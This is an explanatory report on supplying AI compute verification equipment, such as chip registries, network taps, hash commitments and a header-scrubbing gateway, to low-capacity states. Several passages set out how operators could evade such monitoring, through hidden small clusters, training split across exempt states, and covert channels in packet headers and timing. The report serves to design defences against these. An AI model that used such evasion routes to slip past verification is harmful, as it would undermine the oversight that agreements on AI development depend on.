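# Supplying AI compute verification equipment to low-capacity jurisdictions without adding military capability

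## What the equipment is for and who would receive it

AI compute verification means checking how data centres use their AI chips, so that parties to an agreement on advanced AI can tell whether the others are complying. An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models, usually a graphics processor (GPU). Compute is the processing power these chips provide. Developers need it to train a model and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips for months.

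No international agreement today limits the training or use of powerful AI models. But researchers have worked out what one might require, such as a cap on the size of training runs or safety tests before a powerful model is widely used, and what equipment could show whether a data centre complies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) defines "verification mechanisms" as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. A few states could build and inspect such equipment themselves, but many could not and would need someone else to supply it. Supplying it is difficult because equipment that can check AI chips may itself contain AI chips, pick up secrets, or include a way to turn off the monitored chips.

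### Why the checks fall on chips

Chips are physical objects, unlike training data and algorithms, which are files that anyone can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, bases the case for verifying compute on five properties. Advanced AI requires compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are detectable because of their size. Inspectors can measure compute, for instance in operations per second. Its production is concentrated, and one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Finally, compute is excludable, so whoever controls the chips can keep others from using them. The board notes that excludability also makes compute contested, since some countries already enforce export controls on it. Excludability is a problem for a supply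 programme because a device attached to chips can be used to control access to them.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the work of a control regime into three tasks: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. New chips are easier to bring under monitoring because only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need and only ASML makes the lithography machines. Undeclared chips are harder to deal with, and equipment installed in a declared data centre does not help find them. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

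At a declared site, equipment on the network could compute hash commitments, which are short fingerprints of the data entering and leaving the cluster, and pass only the fingerprints to the party doing the checking. The data would stay with the company that runs the site. Later, the checking party would pick some fingerprints, and the company would produce the matching data inside an evaluation environment, an isolated set of computers that would rerun the work to see whether it gives the recorded result. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a version in which the parties jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for this purpose.

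Even with a perfect check of this kind, a state that confirmed a training run had stayed below a set number of operations would still need a separate analysis of whether that limit deals with the danger (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

### Operator, verifier, supplier and recipient

The operator runs the monitored data centre. Technical papers call it the prover because it has to show that its declarations are true. The verifier checks those declarations. Harack and colleagues observe that under some agreements each state would be both prover and verifier, demonstrating its own compliance while checking everyone else's. Supplying equipment to a country that cannot make it involves two more parties. The supplier may be a state, a group of states or an international body. The recipient is the jurisdiction where the equipment is installed or used.

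These four roles can belong to four different parties, as in this invented example. A small coastal state has one large data centre, and the operator is a foreign cloud company. Two major powers have agreed to declare their large training runs, and inspectors from one of them act as verifier because companies from the other rent chips there. The supplier is an international agency that ships the monitoring devices. The coastal state is the recipient. Its customs service admits the devices and its law governs the building, but it doesn't own the chips or read the records. If the equipment leaks information, the coastal state may be the last of the parties to find out and the least able to benefit.

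### What a low-capacity jurisdiction lacks

A low-capacity jurisdiction is a state or territory that cannot build, inspect or maintain verification equipment on its own. It may lack money, but even a rich territory can lack the other things it needs. The jurisdiction needs technical staff who can fit a device to a working data-centre network and repair it, and a laboratory that can examine chips for hidden circuits. Finding hidden circuits is hard for anyone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. The jurisdiction also needs inspectors, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that inspections are labour-intensive. Finally, it needs some intelligence service of its own. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence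 as one of six largely independent layers of verification, so a state without it has one fewer way to find out that a declaration is false.

Scher and Thiergart assume that a government bent on cheating might spend billions of dollars to get around verification. A regulator with a small technical staff would face the same evasion effort that a great power's weapons laboratories would face.

These shortages are part of a wider pattern. AI assurance, the assessment of whether AI systems deserve trust, has developed mainly in advanced economies, according to Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026). According to a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, it is easy to add developing countries to a list of signatories, but inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models for themselves.

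A low-capacity jurisdiction may need equipment because it hosts data centres that others want checked. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* counts only 32 countries that host AI-specialised data centres, but a single unmonitored country would be enough for an operator trying to evade an agreement. The UN board lists renting capacity in another jurisdiction as a way to evade checks that depend on tracing chips or their location. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a journal on defence and strategy, uses a US-China agreement as its test case but acknowledges that a real regime would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. As an example of what a host might offer, the Emirati company G42 has announced that it intends to provide continuous, verifiable information on the location, control and authorised use of the US chips in its data centres. This is still a plan, and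 the United Arab Emirates can afford to carry it out, which a low-capacity jurisdiction may not be able to do.

The same jurisdiction, or one with no AI chips at all, may instead want to check on other states. A state that accepts limits on its own use of AI has an interest in knowing whether the United States and China respect theirs. For that it needs access to records, people who can interpret them, and an evaluation environment it has reason to trust. Otherwise it has to take a larger power's word. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs, makes the general complaint that whoever owns the machines sets the terms.

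The risks depend on whether the recipient is a host or a state that checks others. Equipment for a host sits inside someone else's data centre and sends information out of the country, while equipment for a state that checks others brings in information and perhaps AI chips.

### What a party could gain from the equipment

Added capability here means computing power, intelligence or coercive control that a party would not have without the equipment. That party can be the recipient, the supplier, the verifier, or an outsider who breaks into the system.

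Computing power is the most visible of these gains. Re-running AI work takes AI chips, and Baker and colleagues list small, physically secured clusters among the things a monitoring system would need. Such a cluster can train or run other models after the inspectors leave or whenever they aren't watching.

Intelligence gathering is harder to see and probably harder to prevent. To establish that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and utilisation figures. According to War on the Rocks, those figures could also show how fast a state can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of reports that state only whether a laboratory complied might reveal the timing of its experiments. A rival can also keep the data and analyse them years later with better tools.

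Equipment allows coercive control when it can act on chips as well as report on them. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that four include kill-switches, which would let someone disable chips. Other work keeps detection separate from enforcement. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), for example, the mechanisms detect violations, and governments handle investigation and punishment.

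A promise that supplied equipment adds no capability can mean that it adds none at all or none that matters militarily. The first meaning rules out any gain in computing power, intelligence or control for anybody. The second allows a gain too small to change what a state could do in a conflict or an arms race, and somebody has to decide how small that is. Arms control negotiators faced a similar decision in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements, rather than seismologists' estimates, about how much doubt a government could live with.

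The two standards give different results in practice. A single rack of AI chips for re-running work fails the strict standard of "none at all", but it looks harmless beside the uses that Baker and colleagues treat as large-scale, which involve thousands of chips over several months. That comparison can go out of date, because the compute needed for a dangerous capability may fall over time, as Koopmanschap and Barten stress, and a rack too small to train an advanced model may still be able to run one. Intelligence can't be measured this way, because one fact about one military site could matter more than a year of routine readings. The scale of coercive control is relative, since the power to switch off a single data centre is trivial globally but overwhelming for a country that has only one. The strict standard is the right one for coercive control, and it is attainable in theory because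 a designer can leave the switch out. For computing power and intelligence, a programme that supplies anything useful will probably have to argue for the looser standard and defend its threshold.

### The position in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not yet about inspecting each other's chips. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September they agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to begin a regular dialogue on AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The incident channel was still not operational shortly before their November meeting in Shenzhen, VOA (2026) reported, citing Reuters. In Shenzhen, the two leaders agreed that humans should always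 take part in military decisions involving AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). None of these reported outcomes provides for monitoring a data centre. Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

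Countries that host data centres are already affected by the rivalry between the US and China. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

Both the AI industry and researchers have pressed for verifiable measures. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in its Plan A scenario, in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

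Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out when a pause of this kind could hold. The model has two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop advancing, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a country that secretly resumes work needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. As catch-up time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring. Cooperation fails once the monitoring costs more than either side gains from the pause, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, a little over half of Plan A's five years, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the beginning. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, but they show why the cost of verification matters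 so much. They also make verification look better than it is, because Gan counts the resources that monitoring consumes but leaves out the security risk of revealing information to a rival.

For now, inspectors would rely mostly on physical inspection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates as deployable today. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work lists counting chips, examining them for tampering and setting up cameras as steps that could begin almost immediately. Automated equipment is less mature. Amodo is building a pilot that re-runs AI work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint traffic. The startup Lucid Computing operates a test installation that a government-funded team tries to defeat. Cankaya and colleagues specify a more ambitious device that would fingerprint everything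 entering and leaving a data centre. It is still a design, and they expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration unit.

A demonstration unit is far from being able to withstand a hostile state's attempts to defeat it. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until research made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The UN board collected expert estimates of what it would take to develop mechanisms built into the hardware, and these ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

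As of December 2026, no known programme supplies compute-verification equipment to low-capacity states. The closest is the U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), which offers up to $50 million for a platform to vet and trace shipments of AI hardware, semiconductors and critical minerals, using cryptographic checks on cargo. Panama is the first beneficiary, and the department will choose others once the pilot succeeds. Only US organisations could apply for the funding. According to La Prensa's *Pax Silica* (2026), the system did not yet exist in September, officials were still evaluating bids, and the money was to go to the contractor, with training planned for customs staff. If the platform works, it will help show where chips were sent, but not how they were used.

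Supplying verification equipment to states that cannot make it is therefore still a design problem. Its main precedents are in nuclear arms control, where governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency have decades of experience with inspections and remote surveillance on other states' territory.

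## Working out what a jurisdiction needs

A supply programme first has to decide whether a jurisdiction needs any devices, and most countries don't. Assessors would count the AI chips in the jurisdiction, find out who owns and uses them, and then compare the total with the threshold in the agreement. They would choose equipment last, starting with the least that would let the verifier answer its question. A programme that started with a standard kit would install network taps in countries with nothing to monitor, and each unnecessary device would add to the risk of a leak.

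This example uses three invented states, all low-capacity jurisdictions. State A has no AI cluster. State B has 500 AI chips in a public cluster that its universities and ministries share. State C hosts 20,000 chips that belong to a foreign cloud company. For simplicity, all the chips are Nvidia H100s, a data-centre GPU from 2023 that researchers use as a reference point.

### Counting the chips

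Most AI compute is in two countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The estimate is from October 2026 and is based on customs records. All other countries have the remaining 18% or so.

Cloud companies' own listings show which countries those are. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) counted the cloud regions of six large providers in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres that a provider rents out under one place name. There were 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. "Compute North" countries have chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries have chips better suited to running trained models, and "Compute Desert" countries have no public AI cloud.

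ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the same team's 2025 update found 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were spread over 33 countries, of which 24 could support training and nine only inference. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives a total of 32 countries, as Brookings does, and adds that more than 150 countries have virtually no access to the compute needed for training.

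These lists go out of date quickly. In the 2023 census, the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none with GPUs, but G42 now has enough American chips there to offer continuous reporting on them. S&P Global (2026) reported that six large providers opened 15 more regions in 2025, including Austria's first from a provider of that size.

The lists also leave out quantities. A region with a few dozen GPUs counts the same as one with tens of thousands, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would give a figure. The OECD now collects similar data automatically from the providers' systems, but its data has the same gap. Neither count includes private clusters or government supercomputers. A programme can use such a census to decide which countries to visit first, but not what to install there.

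For that, inspectors have to check the operator's declaration by counting chips on site, the low-technology method that Scher and Thiergart describe. Chips differ in computing power, so the total needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of an H100. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a thousand TPUv7s count as about 2,300 H100-equivalents.

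### Chips that nobody declares

The three tasks that Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish require very different things from a recipient. Devices help keep monitored chips within the rules, and inspectors can have the power cut if they can't resolve a doubt any other way. Tracking new chips happens mostly at a handful of plants abroad, and the recipient mainly contributes customs records. Finding hidden chips succeeds only when every site above the threshold is known.

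Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to remain manageable even if an agreement covers smaller and smaller clusters, because inspectors already know where those chips are. Searching for hidden chips gets much harder as clusters shrink. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size, so analysts can reliably pick it out in satellite images. The cooling units for 1,000 H100-equivalents resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten draw on, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below that size.

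Electricity records have the same problem. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses have loads of that size. An operator that generates its own power doesn't appear in the records. If someone is actively hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also warn that the 10 MW limit comes from a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. Because the limit is on power and cooling, a site small enough to escape notice will hold more computing power as chips become more energy-efficient.

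Knowing who bought a chip is also easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI could trace most frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but it had identified the sites of only 15% of all such chips, or roughly three million. It was looking only for large data centres, so a wider search would find more. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributes 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones.

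Installed equipment can't find undeclared clusters, because taps and sensors monitor only buildings that inspectors have already entered. An operator could pass every check at its declared site while running a second cluster across town. Import records, building permits, the electricity company's list of large steady loads, and whistleblowers are more useful, and a recipient can provide all of these without special devices. Comparing invoices with the chips in the racks may show that some are missing. If the tracking of new chips works, the search is also finite, because it has to cover only the chips already in circulation when the agreement began.

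At the same ratio of power to chips, state C's cluster would draw about 20 MW and be hard to hide. State B's cluster would draw about 0.5 MW, and satellite analysts would probably miss it. The verifier therefore depends more on an honest declaration from B, although B has far fewer chips.

### Who owns and who uses them

A chip's owner, its user and the country where it sits are often three different parties. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder reported that, of the AI hubs the Oxford team mapped worldwide, American companies run 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. A large cluster in a low-capacity jurisdiction is therefore likely to belong to a foreign company. That company's home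 government may have more legal power over it than the host government does.

Ownership can be hard to establish even for very large buyers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined Megaspeed International, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and which press reports describe as the largest importer of it in Southeast Asia. C4ADS found a complicated ownership structure, with owners who may have ties to China. Trade figures also raise doubts about where hardware ends up. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Its median estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

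A host that registers only owners will miss customers abroad who rent chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also leaves them out because it covers only hardware that physically entered China. Until the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, it was generally legal for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in third countries.

A registry needs to record at least the owner, the operator and the largest customers of each cluster. Much of this already exists in billing systems, which record chip-hours, chip types and power draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such records as usable now and formal identity checks on customers as close to ready. Under one proposal it reviews, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could still stay under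 the threshold by renting from several providers in several countries, so somebody has to combine the totals, which a host that sees only its own cluster can't do.

### Choosing the threshold

The same 500 chips can be negligible or subject to licensing, depending on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Those four cap a single training run at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The table below shows how soon the clusters in states B and C could reach those caps. It assumes that each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak at 16-bit precision.

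| Cap on one training run | State B, 500 chips | State C, 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 58 days | 35 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 19 months | 2 weeks |
| 10²⁷ operations | 158 years | 4 years |

B could never break the agreement alone under the highest cap, but under the lowest it could do so within weeks, and an annual visit might miss it.

Other proposals limit a cluster's speed, and their limits vary just as widely. At peak, B's chips perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and C's about 2 × 10¹⁹. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10¹⁷ and prohibit anything above 10¹⁹, so B would need a licence and C's cluster would be illegal. Anthony Aguirre would set both limits ten times higher, so B would be unregulated and C would need a licence. Under a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues, monitoring would start at 16 H100s, the number in two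 ordinary servers.

A low-capacity jurisdiction will rarely set the chip threshold itself, but the threshold determines most of its costs. Nearly all small states would need no verification devices if the threshold were thousands of chips, the scale that Baker and colleagues had in mind, while a threshold of 16 would cover even university departments. If negotiators later lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, a state previously assessed as harmless will need a new assessment even if it has bought no more chips.

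Any exemption for small clusters is risky because of distributed training, in which distant sites work together on one model. Scher and Thiergart point out that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, and that anyone cheating on an agreement would have good reason to split up training this way. Forty clusters the size of B's would together be as large as C's.

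### How the IAEA exempted states with little nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar choice about small states in the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which are International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The full procedures would have burdened a country with only a few grams of uranium in a hospital and served little purpose. In 1974 the IAEA introduced a small quantities protocol that suspended most of these procedures for such countries.

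A state qualified for a small quantities protocol if it had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor or an enrichment plant and held less than set amounts elsewhere. IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013) lists these limits as a weighted total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. The state still had to keep its own accounts of nuclear material and report imports and exports.

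However, the protocol also suspended the checks that would have shown whether a state qualified. The state didn't have to give the IAEA an initial report of its material, and inspectors had no right to verify that the amount was below the limits. If the state built a reactor, it didn't have to provide the design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. By 2005 the protocol was in force in 76 states, according to the IAEA.

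The Arms Control Association reported that the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, offered its governing board a choice between ending the protocol and keeping it with stronger duties. The board kept it. According to the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), the decision of 20 September 2005 closed the protocol to any state with an existing or planned facility, required an initial report and notice as soon as a state decided to build a facility, and restored inspections.

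The new text did not bind states that already had the old one, which contained a loophole dating from 1974. To close it, the IAEA has been exchanging letters with each of these states for twenty years. At the end of 2024, 15 were still on the original terms, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about whether such states are complying. Four switched in 2025, which left 11, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

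An AI agreement could copy the revised protocol almost clause by clause. A state with few or no chips would be exempt from devices and routine monitoring, but it would still declare what it has, even if it has none, and inspectors could visit to check. It would report a planned cluster when it approves the building or the power connection, since chips can be delivered and running within months. The exemption would lapse automatically once the state crossed the threshold. Negotiators should also let the parties change the terms for everyone at once, because AI thresholds will probably need revising far more often than the limit on thorium.

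The analogy fails in one important respect, because an operator can link chips in ten exempt states over a network, whereas two exempt states can't combine their plutonium without moving it across a border. An exemption for chips should therefore depend on how many chips the same owner or customer controls worldwide, as well as on the total in one country. If it depended only on the country's total, small states would become the obvious place to put a forbidden training run.

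### Packages for the three states

The equipment supplied should depend on the claim the verifier has to check. A registry and site visits can establish how many chips there are. Billing records and customer checks show who used them. The verifier needs network taps and re-execution only if there is a dispute about what the chips computed. The packages below assume a cap of 10²⁵ operations per training run.

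| Invented state | What the verifier needs to know | Package | What would move it up a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no AI cluster | Whether that is still true | Annual declaration, customs reports on AI chips, early notice of building plans, right to visit; no devices | A decision to build a cluster, or a shipment that nobody can explain |
| B: 500 chips in a public cluster | Whether the chips are all there and who uses them | A's package, plus a registry of serial numbers, regular counts, billing records and electricity readings | Growth into the thousands, one customer taking most of the capacity, a fast link to other clusters, or a lower cap |
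| C: 20,000 foreign-owned chips | What the chips compute | B's package, plus identity checks on customers, cameras, network taps and re-execution of samples | Already at the top |

State A needs a few trained officials more than it needs hardware. The IAEA guide says a state with a small quantities protocol might have only two people mainly responsible for safeguards, both with other duties. Supplying A with an evaluation environment would be a mistake, because the chips inside it would be A's first AI cluster. If A wants assurance about C, it needs access to the findings from C.

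State B's package relies on cooperation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can identify AI training from power use, network traffic and similar readings with 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators who disguise their work. Billing records and surprise counts are probably enough for a public cluster with hundreds of academic users who would notice if it became unavailable for months. They would not be enough if B's government were the suspected cheat or if the cap fell to 10²⁴. Billing records also reveal which ministry is working on AI and how intensively, so the verifier should receive totals for each customer, with project names removed.

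C needs full monitoring because its cluster could break the cap in two weeks. The case would be weaker at a cap of 10²⁷, which the cluster alone would need four years to reach, but the owner probably has chips in other countries too. The programme can't yet deliver everything in this package. Baker and colleagues list network taps and the analysis of their data among the unsolved engineering problems, whereas whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little preparation. In the meantime, C would have to rely on resident inspectors, cameras and its own customs officers.

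## Devices that record how chips are used

The verifier also needs devices that record activity inside the data centre, because a count of state C's 20,000 chips would not show what they compute. Each kind of device captures only part of that activity, so Baker and colleagues combine them with other evidence in six layers of verification. One layer is a set of security features inside the AI chips that sign records of the chips' work. Two layers use equipment added to the data centre, namely network taps on the cables and analog sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any of the six could verify compliance alone if fully developed, and a cheat would have to get past all of them.

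The verification layers that depend on people would probably be weak in a country that only hosts chips. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people who might disclose what they know. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Few such people would live in state C, where the data centre mostly employs guards, electricians and technicians who replace parts, so the devices matter more there than in California or Beijing.

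### One request through a network tap

The simplest network tap for optical fibre is a splitter, made by fusing two glass fibres so that some of the light passes from one into the other. A processor then turns the copied traffic into hash commitments. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes using an FPGA for this, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures. Reading and hashing the traffic on a 400-gigabit link would take less than a quarter of the capacity of an FPGA that costs about $4,000. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record the activity of traders who have reason to hide it. The German exchange has 60 such devices recording and timestamping its network traffic.

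A working draft by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, traces a single request through a monitored cluster. Suppose that a customer asks a language model running in state C to summarise a contract (the customer and the contract are invented):

1. The request enters the cluster over a tapped link, and the summary leaves over the same link, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The tap receives these bytes mixed with administrators' logins, file transfers and other customers' traffic.
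2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without working out where the request begins or what it contains. It sends no timestamps, because their last digits could hide information. The operator and the verifier each note when a hash arrives.
3. The hashes leave over a fibre with a splitter on it, so that both parties receive the same copy. The contract and the summary stay on site.
4. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
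5. The operator stores the plaintext, meaning the readable traffic itself, and writes a manifest, an index of which hashes cover which requests and files.

Months later, the verifier may pick some of those hashes at random. The operator then has to supply the matching plaintext for re-execution in an evaluation environment inside the data centre. An operator that has lost the data, or supplies data with a different hash, fails the check. An honest operator can also fail because of a software error or a damaged disk, so before the first mismatch occurs, the parties need to agree on how to tell faults from cheating.

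The manifest is necessary because the groups of packets don't line up with the requests. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator has to retrieve both answers to reproduce that hash. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work for each check, and with one hash a month, a single check would mean redoing a month of computing.

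Storage is affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a year of plaintext from 100,000 chips of the H100's generation, all generating text at full speed, would fill 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. By the same arithmetic, the operator in state C would need about €4.5 million of drives, and the verifier would need to store about 40 petabytes of hashes. Hashing 100 packets at a time instead of one would cut the hashes to 0.4 petabytes, which a small state acting as verifier could afford to store itself.

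### Where to put the taps

A tap at the building's edge captures traffic between the data centre and the outside world (north-south traffic). Taps inside the building capture traffic among chips and between chips and storage (east-west traffic). The table gives Cankaya's estimates of the upfront cost at each position.

| Position | What the tap can show | Upfront cost, as a share of the data centre's cost | Main limit |
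|---|---|---|---|
| Building's edge | Requests, answers, files and commands going in or out | Under 0.01% | Doesn't record work that stays inside |
| Links to storage | Which models and datasets the chips load, and when they save results | About 0.3–0.5% | Some existing fibre equipment is incompatible |
| Optical links between chips | Samples of the numbers that chips exchange during training | About 0.2–1.5% | Too much traffic to record in full |
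| Copper links inside a rack | The same exchanges, within one rack | No estimate | Needs the hardware vendor's cooperation |

These are desk estimates for very large sites, not manufacturer's quotes. They cover only parts, not the physical security that stops anyone from bypassing a tap. The reference site is Colossus 1, a data centre with 200,000 chips that xAI built for about $9.3 billion. Cankaya first estimates how much text such a site could produce. A unit of 256 chips generates about 385,000 tokens a second, and each token takes up about 250 bytes once software has wrapped it for delivery, which comes to 0.77 gigabits a second. Nearly 800 units give about 600 gigabits a second for the whole site. Cankaya had no data on what else crosses a data centre's edge, so the estimate allows for 100 times as much traffic. About 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers, which convert between light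 and electrical signals, would still be enough, at a total cost of $885,000.

At the same ratios, state C would need less than $100,000 worth of parts. But the cost of guards, installation and spare units wouldn't fall in proportion, and would probably make up most of the total.

Inside the building, the links that connect one 256-chip unit to the others can carry about 205 terabits a second, more than 200,000 times the unit's share of the edge traffic. Cankaya proposes fitting a splitter to every one of these links and having an optical switch connect one link at a time to an FPGA, chosen at random so the operator can't predict which link is next. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would take about $25,000 of equipment per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price. The cost rises towards 1.5% of the unit's price where taps go deeper into the network and technicians have to replace transceivers that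 don't tolerate splitting.

Splitting also weakens the signal on the working link, and some links in any large network already operate close to the limit. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres to argue that even a small loss of light would measurably raise the number of failures across a fleet. Those failures would take longer to repair in a country with few network engineers.

Copper cables, which connect chips over distances of up to a few metres, are even harder to tap. No passive splitter works on copper, so a tap needs either a modified switch chip or extra electronics in the cable. Both depend on the vendor, and Cankaya expects at least a year before manufacturing could begin. Manufacturers are also putting more chips into each copper-connected group. Google's pods, which use a type of optical link that is also hard to tap, can hold more than 9,000 chips. Taps between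 racks or pods therefore cover a shrinking share of the work, and verifiers will have to rely more on the edge and on storage.

Limited supply supports the same conclusion. Cankaya assumes a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents. At one optical switch for every 256 chips, that stock would need nearly 60,000 switches, but manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya expects a global programme to begin with edge taps, add storage taps over some months or a year, and take several years to reach the links between chips. A supplier could follow the same order in state C and send edge taps with the first shipment, but C shouldn't plan on the others.

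### The Secure Gateway Device

An edge tap is useful only if it hashes all the information that leaves the building. Simply copying the traffic doesn't guarantee this, because features of the traffic other than its content could carry a hidden message. The Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues published in 2026, is a design for an edge tap that removes these features. Every message would pass through the device, which would sit just inside the point where the data centre strips off internet encryption.

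Each packet has a header, which works like the address on an envelope. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so the device overwrites them with random numbers. A party that chose those numbers could hide a message in them, so the operator and the verifier generate them together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. It also hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes to the verifier, while the operator checks that link for anything that shouldn't be there. The two sides don't have to trust the same processor in the device.

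Cankaya and colleagues have so far only simulated the device, in Python, at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at a data centre's edge carries 100 gigabits a second, some 2,500 times as much. Speed is a fairly small problem, since another research group reprogrammed a network switch to clean up headers at 100 gigabits a second. But that group assumed a device that everyone trusts, and according to Cankaya's overview, nobody has yet made a version with the logic fixed in an FPGA, which would be harder to tamper with. Specialists also still need to test the design by attacking it.

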